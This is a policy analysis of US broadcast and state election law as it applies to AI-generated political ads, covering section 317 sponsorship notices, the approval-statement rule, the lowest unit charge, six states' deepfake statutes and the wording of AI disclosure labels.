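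The appeals court narrowed the duty again in 2022, in a case about foreign governments that lease airtime. The FCC had told stations to check federal databases for the names of people leasing time from them. The court threw out that requirement because section 317 obliges a station to seek information from the people it deals with, not to research them. The FCC wrote a new version, and Broadcast Law Blog lists June 2026 as the deadline for most commercial stations to begin complying. Under the same limit, an AI rule built on section 317 could make a station ask the buyer whether an ad contains synthetic media, but probably could not make the station run the ad through a detector.

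### The stand-by-your-ad rule

In 2002 Congress tried to make candidates answer personally for their ads by passing the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, often called McCain-Feingold, which took up an idea North Carolina had enacted in 1999. Clayton Critcher, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls in Counts (2018), *How the 'I approve' tagline boosts nasty political ads*, that John McCain told the Senate candidates would not approve the trash their campaigns were putting out if they had to put their own faces on it.

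Congress put the rule into two statutes. Federal election law requires every television or radio ad from a federal candidate to include the candidate's own statement of approval, whether or not the ad attacks anyone. On television, the candidate must either speak on camera or speak while their picture is shown, and a written version must appear for at least four seconds. The FEC enforces this duty against the campaign.

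The Communications Act adds a financial incentive. A federal candidate whose ad refers directly to a rival for the same office must include an approval statement to keep the right to the lowest unit charge. On radio, the candidate must also name the office. When buying the time, the candidate certifies in writing that the ads will comply. If an ad does not comply, the candidate loses the right to that rate for that broadcast and every later one in the same pre-election period.

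Under the act, a candidate who breaks the rule loses the right to the discount, but the station does not have to raise its price. It may keep charging the low rate if it treats rivals alike. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the condition itself. In 2003, it held that Senator Mitch McConnell could not challenge the condition because his next race was years away.

Paxton's ad refers to a rival, because a synthetic Talarico speaks in it, so Paxton has to approve it in his own voice or risk losing his discount. Viewers can learn from the statement that he is responsible for the ad, but not whether Talarico said the words. The rule also predates cheap voice cloning. If a campaign recorded the approval with a clone of its own candidate's voice, an opponent would have grounds to argue that the candidate had not personally approved the ad.

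### The lowest unit charge

The lowest unit charge is the lowest price that any advertiser is paying a station for the same class and length of spot in the same time period. Class refers to the terms of sale, so a spot that a higher bidder can displace is in a different class from one with a guaranteed place, and it costs less. Candidates are entitled to the lowest unit charge only close to an election, starting 45 days ahead of a primary and 60 days ahead of a general election. At other times, a station may charge them what it charges commercial advertisers for comparable time. The Solicitor General (2026) told the Supreme Court that the discount is meant to give candidates an adequate opportunity to explain their positions to voters.

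In an example from Lerman Senter, a candidate pays $200 for a 30-second radio spot during the morning drive. If the station airs a business's spot of the same class and length that week for $180, it owes the candidate a $20 refund or credit. The station must include volume discounts and bonus spots when it calculates its lowest rate, so a long-standing customer's cheap annual contract can set the price for every candidate until the contract ends.

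The price gap between candidates and outside groups is much larger. According to AdImpact figures reported by the Bangor Daily News, a 30-second spot in Portland, Maine, cost candidates an average of $314 in 2026 and issue groups almost $945. Since 2020, the price had risen by about a quarter for candidates and nearly doubled for groups.

If the candidate then attacks a rival without the approval statement in the 401st spot, the discount is at risk on the remaining 600 spots, at up to $631 each, or about $379,000 in all. That figure is an upper limit because groups and candidates buy different programs on different dates, and a candidate who lost the discount could still argue for an ordinary commercial price, which may be well below what a station charges a PAC in October. Even a third of that sum would give a campaign a strong reason to check the end of its ads for the statement.

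### The FCC's March 2026 notice

The size of the incentive depends on who gets the discount, which became a partisan fight in 2026. On March 30, the FCC's Media Bureau issued what it called a reminder to stations (FCC, 2026). Under the notice, the discount applies to a candidate's own campaign, to joint fundraising committees (which candidates set up with other political committees to raise money together), and to political parties that coordinate their ads with a candidate. Parties would still pay full price for ads made without coordination.

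The bureau reasoned that the Communications Act mentions "authorized committees" alongside candidates and takes its definition of them from election law, under which a joint fundraising committee can qualify. Broadcast Law Blog objected that the notice announced two policies the FCC had never stated before. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters pointed out that the notice's position on coordinated ads also contradicted a brief the Solicitor General had filed in February. However, Lerman Senter's March guide for stations had already treated coordinated party ads as eligible, so they were not an entirely new case.

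Identifying who paid for an ad became more important at the end of June, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The decision could greatly expand the pool of discounted ads, according to *Supreme Court Decision Renews Focus on Political Advertising and Lowest Unit Charge*, from the law firm Wiley Rein.

Four Democratic candidates, Sherrod Brown, Jon Ossoff, Roy Cooper and Kristen McDonald Rivet, went to court. They argued in their *Petition for Review* (2026), filed by Elias Law Group, that the FCC's own rule gives the discount to a "legally qualified candidate", which neither a party nor a joint committee is. They added that the other members of a joint committee, who have no right to the discount, help pay for its ads. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that favors stricter campaign finance rules, warned in a supporting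 brief that super PACs can now join such committees with candidates.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2 to 1 for the candidates on August 25. It held that the statute gives the discount only to legally qualified candidates, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Brown, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission, et al* (2026). The Republican committees asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the Solicitor General supported them despite the February brief. The Court put the ruling on hold on September 4, over Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *National Republican Congressional Committee, et al. v. Sherrod Brown, et al* (2026). The discount period for the November election opened the same day.

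The Court did not decide who was right about the discount. It suggested that the appeals court may have acted too early, because the FCC's commissioners had not yet ruled on the candidates' complaint, according to Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* (2026). The broad reading therefore applied during the midterms, and the hold lasts until the Court disposes of the case.

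Some buyers still paid more despite the discount. In October, Scher (2026) reported in *The Republican Plan to Buy the Election Got Too Expensive* that the Republicans' money advantage had narrowed because they relied heavily on super PACs, which pay more for broadcast ads.

### Whether the approval statement changed attack ads

Congress hoped the rule would reduce attack ads, but Counts reports that the share of negative ads rose from 29% in 2000 to 64% in 2012, and that a CNN analysis put it at 92% in the last week of the 2016 presidential race. We cannot tell from these figures what would have happened without the rule, because outside groups, which do not have to include a candidate's statement, grew enormously over the same years, though candidates' own ads also became more negative.

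Critcher and Minah Jung of New York University asked the narrower question of how the approval statement affects people who hear it. *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness* describes four experiments on about 2,000 people in total. In one, 404 undergraduates watched eight real ads from congressional races, half of them with the approval statement removed. Participants rated how believable each ad was and what they thought of its sponsor. In another, 338 people judged fictional ads, which let the researchers control the content.

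The statement made attacks on a rival's policies more believable and improved opinions of the candidate who ran them. It had no consistent effect on positive ads or attacks on character. Jung and Critcher think policy attacks gained because voters already consider them relevant and doubt only whether they are true. The effect was at least as large as people's tendency to believe their own party's ads. Critcher cautioned that this comparison may exaggerate the statement's effect, since participants mostly did not know the candidates and the ads seldom named a party.

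Two larger experiments, with 639 and 565 people, tested possible explanations for the boost. Telling participants that the law required the statement, and that no regulator had checked the ad, did not remove the boost. Invented taglines also produced one if participants believed that the law required them. Critcher concluded that contact with regulation gave the whole message a "legitimating halo", and that this mattered more than the candidate's implied promise of truth.

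Pacific Standard's *‘I Approve This Message’ Has an Unwelcome Subtext* reports that the boost disappeared when a narrator gave the approval, or when the candidate said only "I'm Steve Kagan, and I'm running for Senate". That result fits the promise explanation better than the halo explanation, so the balance between them remains uncertain. It more clearly suggests having candidates identify themselves without endorsing the content.

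These experiments measured opinions just after viewing, not votes, and none of the findings concern synthetic media. But Paxton's ad about Talarico's positions is close to a policy attack, so if the finding carries over, Paxton's required approval would have made the ad more believable. Drafters should therefore be wary of asking candidates to approve synthetic content in the first person, and should test whether an official-looking AI label makes viewers think someone has vetted the rest of the ad.

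### Experiments on naming donors

Section 317 does not require an ad's notice to list the people behind the group that paid for it. The political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested such a list in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013). They showed 1,213 participants an ad that American Crossroads, a Republican super PAC, had run against Robin Carnahan, the Democrat in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. Some participants then saw a list of the group's five largest donors and the amounts they gave. Others read a news article about the group.

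People who saw the donor list were more supportive of Carnahan, so the list weakened the attack. A news article that named top donors appeared to have no effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). An article saying that the group kept its donors secret hurt the ad more than the list did. Format mattered. Dowling and Wichowsky compared the list to a nutrition label, but participants saw it separately, after the ad. A line of small type during a 30-second spot would compete with the pictures and sound.

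In *Attacks without Consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) then tested whether the kind of sponsor matters. In three experiments, people saw the same attack ad with different sponsors. Candidates did better when a party or, especially, a group made the attack for them. The researchers thought this was most likely because many voters do not connect the candidate with the group's ad. This weakens the stand-by-your-ad rule, because a candidate can avoid the awkwardness of approving an attack by leaving it to someone else.

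### The political file

Stations have kept records of requests for political time since 1938, and the 2002 act wrote a broader version of this requirement into the statute. Stations must record every request by a candidate, and every request for an issue ad on a political matter of national importance, even if no sale follows. The record lists the buyer, the price, the times, the class of time, any refund, the candidate or issue the ad mentions, and the chief officers or directors of a sponsoring group. If a group names only one officer, the station must ask whether there are others.

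For most of that time the file was a folder at the station, and people had to go there to read it. In 2012 the FCC told the biggest television stations in the 50 largest markets to put new records online, and in 2014 it extended the rule to other television stations. Radio, cable and satellite companies followed between 2016 and 2018. Broadcasters had fought the change in court, partly because it let competitors see their prices easily. Stations now have to upload a request within one business day, and the FCC has fined stations that failed to keep proper files.

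Putting the files online made new research possible. In 2012 the news organization ProPublica recruited volunteers to transcribe the documents, many of which were scanned forms that computers could not search. Using files from that year's presidential race, the economist Sarah Moshary found that stations charged PACs on opposite sides different prices for similar time, in ways that reflected how much each side valued particular viewers. Her study required records of individual sales. The files also show some spending that is never reported to the FEC, because an issue ad that doesn't urge a vote may need no federal report if it runs well before an election.

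The file is of limited use for research because it holds contracts and invoices, not the ads, and stations may delete these records after two years. A scholar who wants to compare the 2026 and 2030 midterms needs to save copies now. The file also excludes ads that a station sells only on its website, and the libraries that some platforms keep for online ads follow different rules.

The forms would be easy to change. Stations already list the issues in an issue ad, and some attach a transcript. Another entry could record whether the buyer says the ad depicts a real person saying or doing something he or she did not. A rival candidate or a reporter could then look up that answer while the ad was still running, even if the ad carried no on-screen notice.

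### A discount that depends on an AI label

Congress could also copy the 2002 bargain by amending the Communications Act so that a candidate who airs a deepfake without an AI label loses the lowest unit charge. The FCC could not add this condition itself, because the act gives candidates the discount and sets out when they lose it. States could not change the federal discount either, but a state that gives campaigns public money could require AI labels as a condition of that money.

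Stations would charge more for unlabeled ads but would never have to refuse or edit an ad, which would avoid much of the conflict with the no-censorship rule. Campaigns could still challenge the higher price as a penalty on speech.

Whether the penalty is large enough depends on how much the label hurts the candidate. A study for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found that AI disclaimers raised mistrust of an ad even when it contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. A campaign with one harmless generated shot would probably remove it. A campaign that expected a deepfake to win the race might pay the extra few hundred dollars a spot, or air the ad a handful of times and let news coverage spread it. The penalty would therefore have to follow the 2002 model and cover the rest of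 the pre-election period, not just the offending ad.

The analogy is weaker here because a severe penalty needs a clear trigger. A station can tell by watching an ad whether the candidate's approval is missing, but not whether AI made a crowd larger. The candidate's written certification could include a statement about synthetic media, which a rival could challenge if it were false. But if the definition were as broad as the one in the FCC's 2024 proposal, campaigns would label everything to protect their discounted ad rates. Tying the discount to disclosure would work only if the rule were limited to something like deepfakes of real people.

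The condition could not work for sponsors who never receive the discount. Super PACs and advocacy groups already pay market rates, so they have no discount to lose. Neither do advertisers on streaming services or social platforms, or candidates outside the pre-election periods. The NRSC published its Talarico video online nearly eight months before the general election, so the condition would not have applied to it. The courts have yet to settle whether party committees qualify for the discount, which is the dispute over the March notice. Congress could apply the condition to ads they coordinate with candidates if the FCC's reading survives, but not if the Fourth Circuit's does.

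The larger danger is that sponsors would adapt. Dowling and Wichowsky found that candidates already benefit when a group attacks their opponent for them. A label condition that applied only to candidates would increase that advantage, and a campaign that wanted a deceptive video would have another reason to let a friendly super PAC make it.

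## Defining which content the rule covers

Any penalty for unlabeled synthetic media, including the loss of a discount, requires a definition that a campaign can apply before it releases an ad. Most states have chosen a much narrower definition than the FCC's 2024 proposal, which covered nearly any AI-generated element. They disagree about whether to cover unpaid posts and federal candidates, and about how early in a campaign a rule should begin.

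### How the state laws spread

Texas passed the first state law against election deepfakes in June 2019, and California followed that October. The next states to pass one were Minnesota, Washington and Michigan in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. The Brennan Center (2024) counted 14 states that adopted rules on political deepfakes in the first seven months of 2024. The total rose from 21 states in January 2025 to 28 that July, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

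Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana passed laws in the first half of 2026. Louisiana's governor had vetoed two bills in 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in 2025.

By June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 require labels, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes even when the sponsor labels them, according to Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Public Citizen lists enacted laws in 33 states, but Massachusetts' law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which also leaves 31. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* gives the same total but adds Oregon to the states with bans.

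Later laws have mostly built on existing ones. In September, California postponed the expiration of its older deepfake ban from January 1, 2027, to January 1, 2031, according to *Newsom Signs Election Protection Laws Creating Felonies for Ballot Interference* (2026). That ban is separate from the 2024 laws that a federal court blocked. In October, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose their use of AI, according to WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026). Pennsylvania was already on Public Citizen's list because of a 2025 law.

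### Any use of AI, or only realistic fakes

A broad rule covers an ad based on how it was made. Michigan's requires sponsors of political ads to disclose that they used AI to make a video, graphic or audio message. Violators can be fined up to $250 the first time and $1,000 after that, Bridge Michigan reports. California requires political committees to disclose that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

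A sponsor can follow a rule like this without guessing what viewers will believe. But the rule also covers an AI-generated scene of a factory floor that misleads nobody, and sponsors can argue about which tool they used. In Michigan, someone complained about an ad that appeared to superimpose footage of Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, onto a folder on President Trump's desk. The PAC behind the ad denied using AI. Ordinary editing software can produce a picture that looks the same to viewers.

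A narrower rule covers only content that viewers would believe. Michigan also has a rule of this kind. The Michigan Legislature's *Distribution of materially deceptive media* covers AI-made images, audio and video that falsely show a person saying or doing something, if a reasonable viewer would believe it happened. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* doesn't mention AI. It requires that the fake be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, and that its production depend substantially on technical means rather than on another person's skill at impersonation. A comedian can therefore imitate the governor, but a skilled editor who splices real recordings into a false confession may break the law.

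New York's definition is even broader. The New York State Senate's *Political communication* covers text as well as images and sound, and it applies to content made with any software, so a convincing screenshot of a tweet that a candidate never wrote could need a label.

Texas has the shortest definition. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) defines a "deep fake video" as a video made "with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that didn't happen. The law does not cover still images or sound recordings, so a robocall with a cloned voice would fall outside it.

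Louisiana's new law may be narrower than its supporters intended. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026), a sponsor must label an AI-altered ad if it would look to a reasonable observer like an authentic record of a candidate's speech or conduct *and* would appear to replace another person's likeness with the candidate's. Read literally, this covers a face swap, which is Langehennig's example, but not a candidate generated from scratch, because no other person's likeness is replaced. The law firm Phelps Dunbar omits the second condition from its summary for campaigns, *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026), and a court might read that condition loosely. Drafters can avoid the problem by joining the two conditions with "or".

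Definitions based on realism can also miss violent scenes that fool nobody. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, released an AI-generated ad in which he drove a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. An AI-generated version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, read the required notice. Penelope Tsernoglou, who sponsored Michigan's law, told Bridge Michigan that legislators hadn't considered that such ads might incite political violence.

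A broad definition is reasonable when the duty is easy to meet, such as filling in an extra line on a station's political file. When a violation can lead to a fine or jail, the narrower definition is better because a sponsor can tell what the law forbids. Like Minnesota's, it should cover fakes made with any software, since voters are equally misled whichever tool was used.

### People, events and voting procedures

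Most of these laws require the fake to show a real person. Louisiana protects only candidates and officials who face a recall vote. A generated video of a riot outside a polling place, with nobody recognizable in it, would not violate the Texas, Minnesota or Michigan law.

New York's law covers any realistic "scenario" that did not happen, so a fake riot would need a label there. Many ads that illustrate a prediction might need one too. In 2023 the Republican National Committee used AI to depict the country if Joe Biden were reelected, with a notice that all the ad's imagery was AI-generated. Voters knew those events had not happened yet, but some of the pictures could have passed for news footage.

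Maryland requires a depiction of a person but protects more than candidates. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141* (2026), the maker or distributor must intend to do at least one of the following:

- influence a voter's decision to cast a ballot
- misrepresent facts about registration, voting methods, results or an election official's duties
- persuade someone to sign, or not sign, a ballot petition
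- influence a vote for or against a candidate or ballot issue

A fake clip of an election official announcing the wrong polling date would therefore qualify. So would a robocall like the one that used a clone of Biden's voice in New Hampshire.

For other false claims about voting, Maryland relies on correction. When the state's elections administrator receives a credible report of false information about voting procedures, results or rights, the administrator must publish accurate information, whether or not AI was involved. The administrator can also ask a court to order the material's removal, but cannot seek an order against an online service for something a user posted. The duty does not cover false claims about candidates. This limit is sensible, because election officials know the polling hours but have no special knowledge of what a candidate said in private.

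### Ads and unpaid posts

The FCC's proposed label would have depended on the sale of airtime. The Texas, Minnesota, Michigan and Maryland laws apply to people who distribute a deepfake, whether or not they pay to promote it.

Louisiana's label rule covers "electioneering communications", which either expressly support or oppose a candidate or make sense only as an appeal for votes. The definition includes printed and digital material as well as broadcasts. A sponsor could try to avoid the rule with a deepfake that ridicules a candidate and never mentions voting.

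New York requires a label on political communications from campaigns, organizations and individuals. In May 2026 Bruce Blakeman, who was running for governor, posted a video that used AI to imitate the voices of two elected officials, including Governor Kathy Hochul, saying things neither had said. The original post had no notice that the voices were AI-generated, according to City & State (2026). A rule that covered only paid ads would not have applied to that post or to the NRSC's Talarico video, which spread mostly without paid promotion.

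A rule that covers unpaid posts also covers supporters who share a clip from their phones. Legislators have tried to protect these supporters by requiring proof of what the distributor knew or intended.

### Knowledge and intent

New York's rule requires only that the distributor had "actual knowledge" that the media were materially deceptive, regardless of motive. A campaign that commissions a deepfake will nearly always have that knowledge, but a supporter who distributes the video believing it is real commits no violation.

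Louisiana's duty to label has no intent requirement, but the criminal penalty applies only if the violator meant to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter.

Minnesota punishes someone who knows that an item is a deepfake, or recklessly disregards the possibility. The person must also act without the depicted individual's consent and intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. The last requirement excludes few campaigns, since campaign ads are meant to influence elections. The consent requirement excludes more, because it lets candidates generate flattering scenes of themselves, such as a visit to a disaster area that never happened.

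Michigan's law requires much more. The distributor must know that the media falsely represent someone, and must intend both to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects and to change how people vote by deceiving them. Both results must also be reasonably likely. These requirements protect careless users from liability, but they give a well-advised sponsor several ways to contest a case.

Maryland requires only recklessness, but the deepfake must produce "materially false information" and either cause or be intended to cause harm to a voter, potential voter or petition. The legislature did not define harm and left candidates off the list, and Langehennig warns that misleading voters about a candidate does not by itself prove a violation. Prosecutors could argue that a deceived voter has been harmed, but a court would have to accept that reading before the law did much against attack ads.

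Where prosecutors must prove intent to deceive, as in Texas, a sponsor who uses an inadequate label can also point to it as evidence of honesty. A faint label in a corner is weaker evidence than a large one, but it may still create doubt about the sponsor's intent.

### Federal candidates

*Tex. Election Code Section 251.006* excludes federal candidates from the part of the code that contains the state's deepfake offense. Louisiana's new label rule also excludes them, but indirectly. It borrows its definition of "candidate" from the state's campaign finance law, which leaves out people running for federal office, so a fabricated video of a congressional candidate needs no AI label there.

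But Louisiana has a second law, which covers campaign calls that use AI to copy a public figure's voice. Phelps Dunbar's summary lists elected federal officials as public figures. A call with a sitting senator's cloned voice therefore seems to need a disclosure, while a video ad that clones that senator's voice during a reelection campaign does not.

Minnesota's definition of candidate includes people who seek federal office. Michigan's law on deceptive media also covers federal elections, but state officials do not apply the state's separate, general AI label requirement to federal candidates because it is part of the campaign finance act, which excludes them. Legislators had meant the label requirement to cover federal campaigns, according to Bridge Michigan.

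A state that excludes federal races from its rule avoids an argument over whether federal election law displaces its own, but the rule then misses the races with the best-known deepfakes of 2026. A state that is willing to defend the wider law in court should name federal candidates expressly, as Minnesota does.

### Days before the election

The most common window is the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. California's blocked 2024 law applied from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days afterward.

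Minnesota's deepfake ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election. The convention window covers contests for a party's endorsement, which a window counted back from Election Day could miss. However, the ban can lapse between the convention and the start of absentee voting.

New York, Maryland and Louisiana set no fixed number of days. In Louisiana, closeness to the election is one factor in deciding whether a message is an appeal for votes.

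A short window before an election restricts less speech and focuses on the period when a victim has little time to respond. But a sponsor can publish a deepfake before the window opens and leave it online. The best solution is to regulate each distribution, as Michigan does. A sponsor who posts a deepfake in March and promotes it again in October has distributed it within the 90 days before a November election.

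Texas legislators have tried and failed to remove the 30-day limit, Common Dreams reports. One of them, Talarico, filed *H.B. No. 2795* in 2025 as a state representative. The bill would have removed the limit and created an offense for altered still images. A clear label would have been a defense for an image but not for a video. The bill did not become law. It also kept the exclusion of federal candidates, so it would have done little for him as a Senate nominee.

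### What the laws exempt

New York and Maryland expressly exempt satire and parody. The other four laws don't, but Minnesota, Michigan and Louisiana exclude anything that a reasonable person would not take as real. If many viewers believe a realistic joke, a reasonable-person test offers its maker little protection, while an express exemption may still apply. However, a sponsor can call almost any attack satire to claim the exemption. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Bridge Michigan that satire and parody are protected "no matter what", so a legislature cannot solve this problem by leaving out the exemption.

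New York and Maryland have separate protections for news organizations that make clear the material is fake or of doubtful authenticity. Both states also leave intact Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

State rules for stations vary widely. Minnesota exempts a station only when federal law makes it carry a candidate's deepfake. Louisiana exempts any media company that had no input into or control over a paid ad. In New York a station must have its own label requirements and give them to buyers. Maryland exempts a paid station that made a good-faith effort to check, and one that federal law requires to run the ad.

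### Penalties

Maryland has the harshest maximum penalty. In Texas, according to the Texas Legislature's *True Source of Communication*, the offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

| State | Content | Window | Does a proper label make it legal? | Maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Video of a real person | 30 days | No | 1 year, $4,000 |
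| Minnesota | Realistic video, audio or images of a person | 90 days before a party convention, and from the start of absentee voting | No | 90 days, $1,000 |
| Maryland | Realistic images, audio or video of a person | None | No | 5 years, $5,000 |
| Louisiana | AI-altered ads about state and local candidates | None | Yes | 2 years, $2,000 |
| Michigan (deceptive media) | Realistic AI images, audio or video of a person | 90 days | Yes | 90 days, $500 |
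| New York | Realistic images, audio, video or text | None | Yes | No criminal penalty in the section; a candidate may seek an injunction and legal fees |

Repeat offenders face up to five years in prison in Minnesota and Michigan. Minnesota also sets a maximum of 364 days in jail for someone who intended to cause violence or bodily harm.

These fines would not trouble a large committee. Maryland's $5,000 fine is about the price of five 30-second spots at the rate issue groups paid in Portland, Maine, in 2026. A consultant may worry more about jail. Minnesota's penalty suits candidates best, because a convicted state or local candidate forfeits the nomination or office. But Minnesota cannot take away a U.S. Senate seat, and forfeiture does not affect PACs, which hold no office.

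### A right in one's own likeness

Some candidates may be able to sue without relying on election law. The right of publicity traditionally lets people stop others from using their name or face to sell things, and some states have extended it to cover AI imitations of their appearance and voice. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, Wiley Rein's guide for advertisers, gives Montana and Virginia as examples. Wiley Rein explains that a candidate there could sue over an AI imitation much as an owner sues over a copied trademark or copyrighted work.

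The central issue in such a suit is whether the candidate gave permission, and a label disclosing how the video was made does not supply it. The claim also does not depend on how near the election is. It may help a candidate in a state without an election deepfake law, such as Virginia after the 2025 vetoes. Hawaii, whose election deepfake law a court had struck down, adopted a measure in July 2026 on digital imitation of a person's voice, face or likeness, according to Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026).

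Likeness laws protect the person in the video rather than the voters who watch it. They give nobody a claim over an invented riot or a false polling date. The candidate usually has to bring the case, whereas Minnesota's election law also lets the attorney general and local prosecutors seek an injunction. Some likeness laws exempt political campaigns entirely, with good reason, because a politician with a property right in his own face could use it against a critic whose video fooled nobody.

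Talarico's campaign has described its complaint in similar terms. After another group's ads in June, spokesman JT Ennis told PolitiFact that opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI." In a state that recognized the right and did not exempt campaigns, the NRSC could not answer such a claim merely by showing that Talarico wrote the tweets.

### The Talarico ad under six laws

The NRSC released its Talarico video on March 11, 237 days before the general election. The table applies the six laws as written, supposing that a party committee had released the same video on the same day about a Senate nominee in each of the other five states. It assumes that neither federal law nor the First Amendment overrides these laws.

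| State | Does the law cover the ad? | Would its small "AI GENERATED" notice be enough? | Does it matter that he wrote the tweets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No. It excludes federal candidates, and the ad came out long before the final 30 days | A label is no defense, but it could help rebut an intent to deceive | No. He never gave the reading |
| Minnesota | Yes, if a party's nominating convention took place by June 9 | No. The law has no label defense | Very little. The performance is still conduct that never happened |
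| Maryland | Uncertain. Prosecutors must prove materially false information and harm, and the sponsor could claim satire | No. The law has no label defense | Yes. The accurate tweets weaken the claim of false information |
| Louisiana | No. It excludes federal candidates, and the video may not count as a face swap | The wording probably would; the size is doubtful | No. The video would still look like an authentic recording |
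| Michigan (deceptive media) | Not in March. It could if the sponsor distributed the ad again in the last 90 days | No. The notice is too small and omits that the conduct did not occur | Somewhat. The sponsor could deny that the fake performance was meant to change votes |
| New York | Yes, unless a court accepts it as satire | No. The wording is wrong and the type is too small | No. The scene did not occur |

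The satire exemption is a serious obstacle in Maryland and New York. The "dramatic reading" and the closing scream suggest a joke, but the figure has a realistic face and voice and reads fairly normally in between.

The notice fails in Michigan and New York for two reasons. New York requires lettering at least as large as the other text in the video, and Michigan requires it to be at least as large as most of that text. The tweets on screen are much larger than the notice. Both states also require more than a mention of AI. A sponsor in New York must disclose that the video "has been manipulated". In Michigan the notice must also tell viewers that the speech or conduct did not occur, and it must stay readable throughout.

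The NRSC's defense that the video showed Talarico reading his own words is stronger under laws that cover false information than under laws that cover false scenes. But it doesn't apply to the remarks the committee added. In one, the synthetic Talarico calls a tweet "so touching", according to KEYT. A jury in Maryland could find that line false and still doubt that it was material.

A legislature that wants to allow reenactments of accurate quotations could exempt them if the sponsor uses the exact words, gives their date and source, and adds nothing. The NRSC could have met that standard by cutting the synthetic Talarico's added comments. Viewers would still have seen a convincing video of a reading that never took place, so the exemption should also require a prominent label.

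## Writing the AI label and testing whether it works

The NRSC's notice on its Talarico video was accurate, but its wording and size would not have met the legal requirements in Michigan and New York. A legislature that wants a label has to choose the label's wording, size and time on screen. Researchers have tested some of these choices, though seldom on political ads.

### Process labels and truth labels

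A process label describes how the content was made, while a truth label indicates that something in it did not happen. Most official labels are process labels, including the sentence the FCC wrote for every station in 2024. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), an interview with Scott Brennen of New York University, quotes the labels that Michigan and Florida require. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation used a more generic sentence in its own experiment, according to Campaigns & Elections. The Republican National Committee wrote its own notice for its 2023 ad about a second Biden term.

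| Label | Words in full | Seconds to speak | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal for radio: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence" | 14 | 5.6 | Process |
| Florida: "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence" | 16 | 6.4 | Process |
| Michigan: "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" | 17 | 6.8 | Process and truth |
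| New York: "This video has been manipulated" | 5 | 2.0 | Process |
| Consultants' experiment: "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" | 10 | 4.0 | Process |
| Republican National Committee: "Built entirely with AI imagery" | 5 | 2.0 | Process |

The times assume a narrator who speaks 150 words a minute.

The kind of label a state can use depends on what its law covers. Michigan's wording is always accurate because the state requires it only on scenes that never happened. A state that regulates every use of AI cannot use the same wording, since a generated shot of a factory may illustrate a real plant. That state has to use a process label, which doesn't tell viewers whether AI invented the candidate's confession or only the background. FIRE argued in its comments that the FCC's notice was likely to mislead.

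Accurate labels can mislead too. Viewers of the NRSC's video would learn from Michigan's wording that Talarico never gave the reading, and some would wrongly conclude that he never wrote the tweets. "Talarico wrote these posts but never read them aloud" would be clearer and is only nine words long. But a statute cannot supply a sentence for every ad, and sponsors who write their own will tend to be vague. A reasonable compromise is for the statute to set the required sentence and let the sponsor add a correction next to it.

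The label also affects how people think an ad was made. Brennen's team asked participants which technologies might have produced the ads they saw. People who saw Michigan's label, which doesn't mention AI, mostly chose tools such as video editing, as did people who saw no label. A voter mainly needs to know that a confession is false, so a mistake about how it was made matters less.

### Fitting the label into a 30-second spot

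Suppose Jane Smith, a Senate candidate, buys a 30-second radio ad that uses a clone of her opponent's voice. At 150 words a minute, she has 75 words, and she needs some of them for notices.

| Spoken part | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| "Paid for by Smith for Senate" | 6 | 2.4 |
| "I'm Jane Smith, candidate for Senate, and I approve this message" | 11 | 4.4 |
| The FCC's proposed AI notice | 14 | 5.6 |
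| Everything else | 44 | 17.6 |

The notices would take up two-fifths of a 30-second ad. In a 15-second ad, they would leave Smith about six words. If the FCC had adopted its rule and she were running in Michigan, she might have needed the state's sentence as well, which would have left her 27 words in a 30-second ad. The FCC would also have let the station read the FCC notice just before the ad. The notice would then have taken none of Smith's time, but it would have used almost six seconds that the station could have sold.

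Television ads can show notices in writing while the narrator keeps talking, so they lose less time. However, the sponsor line, the candidate's written approval and the AI notice can all appear together for four seconds. With the wording above, viewers would have to read 31 words in that time, about three times the narrator's speed, and few could read them all. According to the Federal Register, the FCC asked the public where the AI notice should go in relation to the candidate's approval, but it never settled the question. A rule should at least forbid the AI label from sharing the screen with other notices.

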